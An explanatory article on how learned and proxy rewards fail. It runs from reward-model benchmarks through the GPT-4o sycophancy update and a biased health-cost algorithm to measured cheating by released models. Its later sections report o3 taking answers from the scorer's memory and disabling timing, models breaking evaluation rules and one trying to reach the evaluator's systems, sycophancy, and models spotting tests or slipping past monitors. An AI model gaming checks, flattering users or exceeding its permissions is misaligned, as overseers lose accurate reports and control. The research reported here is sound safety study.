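A reward model is often trained alongside an agent, using people's comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour. If the agent then behaves well, the reward model looks good too. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it was good by freezing the learned reward and training a new agent on it from scratch. The experiments used small control tasks, with simulated comparisons based on a known true reward.

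One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. The researchers kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. With more training, the original agent performed better but the new agents performed worse.

Their likely explanation is that a well-trained agent mostly runs well, so the comparisons contain little about how to get from flailing to running. A new agent starts by flailing, and the reward model has hardly any data on that. This is learner shift, even though the new agent used the same algorithm as the old one and differed only in its starting point. The effect didn't appear in a simpler grid task, so it may depend on the setting.

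A later method did better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that new agents trained on its repaired rewards came close to the best possible behaviour in the traffic, glucose and pandemic simulators. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as were used during the repair. This is sensible, but it means a developer can't assume the reward will still work with a stronger learner.

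Razin and colleagues ran a related test on language models, using four public reward models. The reward model that produced the largest true gain varied with the language model they trained.

### Right scores for the wrong reasons

A learned reward can also match the true reward on all its data while computing something different. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained one for a small grid where an agent earns 1 point for reaching and covering a goal block. Covering the block hides it, so the learned reward was close to 1 when no goal block was visible and close to 0 otherwise.

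The researchers confirmed this with handmade images. The learned reward was close to 1 when they deleted the goal, although the agent had reached nothing. It was about 0 when the grid had two goals and the agent reached one of them.

Surprisingly, an agent trained on this reward in the two-goal grid still did well. The reward's scores were wrong, but they still favoured reaching a goal. Michaud and colleagues predict a real failure if the grid also contains an object that removes all the goals when touched. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn nothing on the true reward. They didn't run this experiment, but the prediction is very plausible.

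A reward model trained on the Atari game Seaquest relied on the score display. With the display hidden, the learned reward became much noisier. Agents trained on this noisier reward still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for agents trained on the true reward, so a learned reward can be of some use even without the information it mainly relied on.

Reward models for language models also pick up irrelevant clues. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that they tend to favour answers from the language model they were built on. Some newer reward models write out reasons before choosing an answer. *R-Align* (2026) checked these reasons and found that the models' accuracy in choosing answers only weakly predicted the results of training. A score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one benchmark.

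### Whether accuracy predicts the result of training

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, so it matters whether that accuracy predicts anything. *RewardBench 2* is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by using each one to choose the best of 16 answers on standard tasks, such as maths and coding. The correlation between benchmark score and task score was 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model called Tulu with PPO. Before PPO, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table below shows five of the results. Its best-of-16 and PPO columns come from different sets of tasks.

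| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, highest score | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tulu, trained for too long | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, different training data | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Deliberately trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but training a language model with it brought almost no improvement. Training with a reward model that scored 23 points lower produced a much better language model. Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training.

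Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. However, Malik and colleagues had deliberately trained three of the reward models on reversed labels, and without those three the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but it was misleading for choosing among the decent ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a good reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the top-scoring reward model.

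Most of these cases are not reward hacking. A language model that goes from 54.1 to 54.5 has failed to improve on the base policy, but it hasn't become worse. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any later drop in performance.

The pattern appears on more than one benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

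### Why an accurate reward model can train badly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the language model is likely to write, training has little to work with, even if the order is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

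(variance of the reward)^(−1/3)

The variance here is over the language model's own answers. If it is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

The main experiment compared five ordinary reward models with an artificial one that always ranked answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. All the rewards were put on the same overall scale. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. The correlation was −0.51 for accuracy on the public dataset and −0.28 for accuracy on the language model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

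These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was built to illustrate the argument. Razin and colleagues say the negative sign depends on which reward models are included. The experiment also favours reward models that produce fast learning. With longer training, the true reward under a less accurate model levels off sooner and may fall. Variance helps to explain slow progress, but accuracy still matters for avoiding reward hacking.

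Errors in a reward can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show this with a simplified model of training, in which the push towards an answer is

(its probability) × (its reward − the average reward)

Take an invented case with three possible answers.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push under the true reward | Push if the mediocre answer gets 0 |
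|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 59% | 0 | −0.124 | −0.006 |
| Mediocre | 40% | 0.5 | 0.116 | −0.004 |
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

Training on the true reward mostly makes the mediocre answer more likely, because that answer is common and its reward is above average. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stay stuck near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, only the excellent answer becomes more likely.

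Accuracy tests weight all errors equally, even though some do more harm in training. Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that weight errors by that harm. These versions usually predicted results better, but the correlation was still weak in some cases. They also depend on the language model being trained, so no single ranking of reward models could work for every language model.

### Training on cases like the test

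A related problem arises when developers train on examples that resemble their test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this in Claude models. They started from a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in its safety training, which is an example of environment shift. The training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while the test had the model acting on its own with tools.

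Training the model on examples of good behaviour in thousands of similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only to 15 percent. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent, and with more data to about 1 percent. But training on such dilemmas didn't improve results on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. The test had become part of the development set, so a good result on it was no longer strong evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

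A different dataset, made up of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked better. The model doesn't have to use tools or resist temptation itself in these conversations. With 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this data, the model did as well on the test as with 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and better on the audits.

Breadth was one reason, but the quality of the answers mattered as much as the choice of situation. One step in making the advice data had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly better than before.

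Other broad changes to training also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In reinforcement learning, adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat tasks reduced misbehaviour on the test faster, even though the tools were useless for those tasks.

Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate written examples, without a reward, so they aren't evidence about overoptimisation. But Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the training examples with a reward model, the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even worse than using a language model told to reject bad behaviour. The researchers believe the preference model was unreliable in these unfamiliar situations.

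The audits are Anthropic's own, and they cover a limited set of failures. Kutasov and colleagues also say that these methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training tasks that encourage it.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

If the trouble is that the language model moves away from the comparisons, developers can collect new ones as it moves. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

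k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d × (α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of refreshing. It grows with the logarithm of k, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and it must fail for very large k because the benefit can't grow forever.

Experiments by Razin and colleagues give some support for training a reward model on comparisons of the language model's own answers. A reward model trained only on these comparisons was right about 66 percent of such pairs, compared with 59 percent for one trained on the public dataset. However, it was right on only 63 percent of pairs from the public dataset, compared with 76 percent for the other model. Training on a mixture in which three quarters of the prompts used the language model's own answers nearly matched the better result on both tests, with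 66 percent on the model's own answers and 73 percent on the public dataset. Razin and colleagues collected the comparisons of the model's own answers once, before training, so they didn't test refreshing them repeatedly.

The HalfCheetah result suggests keeping older examples as well, because in that experiment people could have kept comparing the agent's latest behaviour indefinitely without learning much about bad running. Wang and colleagues worry that a language model and a reward model that keep adapting to each other may end up with the same blind spots.

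### Averaging several reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models whose scores are combined, usually by averaging. McKinney and colleagues tested one in a grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agent rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room. A single reward model sometimes assigned a very high reward to a place in the outer room, and a new agent trained on that model would go there and earn almost none of the true reward.

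With the outputs of five reward models averaged, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The five models gave falsely high values in different places, so averaging reduced these errors. The ensemble made hardly any difference to the original agent, so a developer who watched only that agent would have seen no reason to use an ensemble.

Averaging the scores of several reward models can't remove an error that all of them share. If five models have independent errors of 1 point, their average is typically off by about 0.45 points, but if all five overrate long answers by 1 point, so does the average. Reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors. Aouad and colleagues cite work on language models in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate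 reward hacking".

### Replacing the reward model with a checker

For some tasks, a program can check the answer by comparing the result of a maths problem with the known solution or by running tests on code. Such a checker isn't trained on comparisons between answers, so there is no training data for the language model's answers to drift away from, and flattery doesn't affect the result.

But a reward based on automatic checks is still a proxy. Shang and colleagues point out that maths checkers usually ignore the steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that no set of tests covers everything a program should do. Wang and colleagues add that a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a valid derivation.

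Malik and colleagues ran into these problems while building their benchmark. Differences in rounding, units and wording made automatic marking of maths answers so unreliable that they checked every maths example by hand. Another part of the benchmark uses instructions that a program can verify, such as answering without the letter "u", but a useless answer can satisfy that instruction. The team also dropped some of the strictest instructions, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because following them made the answers noticeably worse.

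Partial credit, such as a reward for code that passes some of the tests, is meant to make a checker more informative. Shang and colleagues found that it can backfire when the language model is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones. Partly correct code is then like the mediocre answer in the table, and training promotes it ahead of code that works.

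## Observations of systems in use

Researchers running an experiment can change the reward and see whether the behaviour changes, but outsiders usually see only the behaviour of a commercial product. To attribute that behaviour to a proxy reward, they would also need to know what the reward was, which tests it passed and, ideally, what happens when the developer trains the same model without it. Developers rarely publish all of this, but OpenAI published part of it in 2025 after releasing a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

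### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post-mortem OpenAI published first, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

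OpenAI trains these updates with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

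Changes can together cause harm that none of them would cause alone. In an invented example, the total reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and user ratings, and two separate changes each move 30 percent of the weight to user ratings.

| Answer | Primary signal | User ratings | Total after one change | Total after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

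The frank answer still earns more after either change alone, so a team that tested the changes separately would see no problem. But it earns less once ratings carry more than half the weight.

OpenAI tested the combined model on fixed sets of questions (offline evaluations), and the results generally looked fine. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said after talking to it that it "felt" slightly off, though some of them were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

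The A/B tests, the last before release, measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. Training had just been maximising partly the same kind of signal, so good results were likely whether or not the answers had improved. OpenAI overruled the expert testers, whose warnings were the only ones that didn't depend on users' approval.

This was mainly behaviour shift. Ratings are probably a decent guide to the quality of earlier models' answers, where a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Training on the ratings then produced more flattering answers, and a thumbs-up for flattery is much weaker evidence of quality. But behaviour shift doesn't explain why the model was released, because people in the A/B tests were already getting the flattering answers. The flattery was in the development set, and nobody was scoring it properly.

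The rewards also had what Pan and colleagues call a scope error. Each rating covered one answer, but the harm from a chatbot that endorses every impulse could take weeks to appear. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

The ratings probably contributed to the change in the model's behavior, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of it they caused. OpenAI knows its own reward signals, so its explanation is more credible than an outsider's guess. But it called the explanation an early assessment, it had changed several things at once, and it didn't report retraining the model without the new signal. It also didn't disclose the weights, what the primary signal was, how large or long the A/B tests were, or how often the old and new versions flattered people.

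OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. This last promise is the most useful because it also applies to bad behaviour that a sycophancy test would miss. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported substantial reductions in sycophancy.

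Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* recounts how OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived, then restored it for paying users within about a day after an intense backlash. There was another backlash when OpenAI moved to retire the model for good in February 2026. OpenAI had withdrawn the April version long before, so these users weren't necessarily asking for more flattery. But their attachment shows how hard it would be to judge from approval alone whether a model is good for its users.

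### The goblins

Later in 2025, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often, a habit that none of the company's tests checked for. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced much of this to a reward.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. The check included the word "goblin" only because a safety researcher had come across it a few times and asked to have it included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. These increases didn't look very alarming, but usage rose further with GPT-5.4.

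The second investigation found that Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. Such mentions were about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets audited.

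OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit spread. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. If they tripled from 30 to 90 per thousand answers under Nerdy, for example, they might go from 1 to 3 per thousand elsewhere. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop, in which the model's own outputs, goblins included, went into the examples for later training. It found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

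Within the Nerdy personality, this was ordinary reward misspecification, because the reward favoured a word when the designers wanted a style. Outside it, the Nerdy reward did not apply, so a model that mentions goblins when answering a tax question may earn nothing extra, whereas an agent that dumps dust to collect it again still earns reward. The goblin mentions outside the Nerdy personality are therefore closer to a training side effect than to reward hacking, and a test of the reward under Nerdy instructions alone would have missed them.

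The evidence for the cause is better than in the GPT-4o case because OpenAI looked at what the reward favoured, but it still doesn't come from an experiment. Mentions of the creatures dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but that took the personality's instructions out of use without undoing what the model had already learned from the reward. OpenAI has since removed the reward from training and filtered the data, but it hasn't reported how a model trained that way compares. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

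### Health-care costs as a stand-in for need

An older case doesn't involve reinforcement learning, but the evidence about its cause is stronger. US health systems use software to select patients with complex needs for extra help managing their conditions. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such program, which predicted each patient's future health-care costs and used the prediction as a measure of need. According to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, the program reaches 70 million patients a year, and similar programs together reach 150 to 200 million.

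Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients who got the same risk score from a health care algorithm. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that, among patients the algorithm rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those who got extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5 percent.

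The developers wanted to predict future health needs, but health records have no direct measure of them, so they predicted cost instead. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, testimony to the US Senate, explains that this went wrong because sick people generate costs only if they get care. Black patients with the same conditions often get less care because of discrimination and barriers to access.

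Suppose hospitals spend $1,000 a year per chronic condition on one group of patients and $800 on another, and a program offers help to anyone whose costs will reach $5,000. Patients in the first group qualify with 5 conditions, while those in the second need 6.25, or 25 percent more. Cost tracks illness perfectly within each group, but even a program that predicts cost without any error requires patients in the second group to be sicker before they get help.

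The real program predicted costs well. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that its predictions were equally accurate for Black and white patients, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check. As with GPT-4o, the test scored the system on the proxy, which here was cost. The failure did not require a distribution shift, because the difference between the groups was already in the historical data. Anyone who compared risk scores with records of actual illness could have found it before release.

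Obermeyer and colleagues also changed the target and measured the effect, which OpenAI didn't report doing. In one example, a target that included more than future cost reduced the bias by 84 percent, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. This is good evidence that the choice of proxy caused most of the disparity.

The study didn't name the program, but New York regulators identified it as Impact Pro and wrote to its owner, UnitedHealth Group. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes their demand that the company show the program wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. Two US senators also wrote to large insurers. Even so, Obermeyer told the Senate in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms he had studied were still in use. He recommended that public health programmes require developers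 to state what their algorithms predict, so that nobody can sell a prediction of cost as a prediction of need.

### Counting how often released models cheat

Outsiders can't inspect the rewards behind a commercial language model, but they can give the model tasks and count how often it cheats. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, describes examples from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure the running time, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

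How often models cheated varied widely by task. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set, RE-Bench. The rate across all of RE-Bench was more than 43 times the rate on HCAST. METR suggests this may be because models could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, though the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

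To make its tasks robust to cheating, METR had first tried them on people and language-model agents. Its scoring functions were therefore proxies that had passed a test, but o3 found loopholes that the earlier testers hadn't. The people had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. This resembles learner shift, except that the scores were used only to measure o3, not to train it.

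METR also tried asking o3 not to cheat. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that on one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original instructions, and in 95 percent when the instructions asked it to use only methods the designer had likely intended. There were only 20 runs of each, so the increase could be due to chance, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem. o3 could recognise the cheating. When asked ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task fitted the user's intention, it answered no every time.

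Newer models still cheat. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into simulated computers, within set rules. Every model tried to break the rules in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that the rate of attempts for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent. In one case, AISI had mistakenly made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

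The widest comparison so far is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, cheating ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9 percent. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

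Even the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, could matter in heavy use. If an agent had 100 opportunities to cheat each day and took each one at that rate, it would cheat at least once on 55 percent of days (1 − 0.992^100). But a benchmark of this kind measures how often a model cheats in situations chosen to test for cheating, and does not measure how often those situations come up in ordinary work.

### Why a cheating rate doesn't reveal its cause

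Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says that reward hacking is "often learned in training", when a model gets rewarded for passing a check without doing the task. This is probably right as a general explanation, and it gives some support to treating these rates as measurements of how badly each company specified its rewards. But the rates can't confirm the explanation for any particular model.

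A model earns no reward for its score on METR's tasks. METR notes this and treats the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and kept doing so on similar tasks. This requires inferring that some training reward had a loophole and that the model exploited it often enough for the habit to stick. Evaluators who see only the finished model can't check either inference. NIST, the US standards agency, says only that models may have had chances to learn such strategies during training.

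Some of the cheating has other possible explanations. A model may treat a hacking exercise as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten a rule. METR excluded one task from its results because models kept using forbidden operations and METR couldn't tell whether they were exploiting the scorer or had forgotten the instructions.

AISI found no clear relation between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour. This is sensible, but the five models differ in too many ways to show which details matter. Gemini 3.8 Flash might cheat more than GPT-6.2 Astra because its training tasks had more loopholes, or because Google did less afterwards to discourage cheating. The first problem calls for repairing the rewards, and the second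 for more safety training.

A low rate of detected cheating could mean that a model rarely cheats or that monitors miss its cheating. METR warns that if developers punish the cheating their monitors detect, they may train models to cheat in ways the monitors miss. Detection is already imperfect. In one comparison, METR's two methods both found two cases of cheating, but the first found two more that the second missed, and the second found one that the first missed. NIST says its figures show what its tool detected and aren't an absolute claim about any model.

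A developer, unlike an outside evaluator, could establish the cause by finding a reward that reinforces cheating, fixing it, retraining the model and comparing the two versions on the same tests.

### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can also try to make their tests more like real use, partly because models can usually detect when they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour. It labelled about 99 to 100 percent of runs from several standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. A model that detects a test might behave differently during it, which makes good results less reassuring.

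To forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, researchers start with real conversations between users and an older model. They replace the older model's last reply with one from the new model, then use another model to grade the result for various kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour in these simulated conversations is the forecast. After release, they grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the two rates. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

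OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, between August 2025 and March 2026. Its predicted rates of misbehaviour had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13, close to what chance would produce.

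For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the method after GPT-5.4 came out, so these weren't quite pre-release forecasts.

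GPT-5.1 had picked up a form of reward hacking in which it used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues later concluded that an automated review of simulated conversations would have caught this before release. The simulation's largest error concerned the same behavior in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The large errors came mostly from differences between the simulated software and the real product, and less from changes in what people asked. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

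This approach addresses environment shift by testing the new model on real users' requests. It only partly addresses behaviour shift, because the new model writes a single reply to a conversation that an older model conducted. With GPT-4o, OpenAI worried about harm from flattery that builds up over many exchanges, which could be hard to see in one reply. People may also use a more capable model for new things that old conversations can't represent. The approach will also usually miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10 percent chance of including it.

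Developers still depend on evidence from after release to find failures that no test anticipates. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to look for signs in users' responses that something has gone wrong. This method would not have prevented the GPT-4o update from reaching people, but it might help developers notice a subtler habit, such as the goblins, sooner.

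Outside evaluators don't have ChatGPT's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were within a factor of about three of the real rates of misbehaviour on average, which is good for data that old. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or about finished work. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little that resembles agents' work, where METR, AISI and Gray Swan have been finding the cheating.
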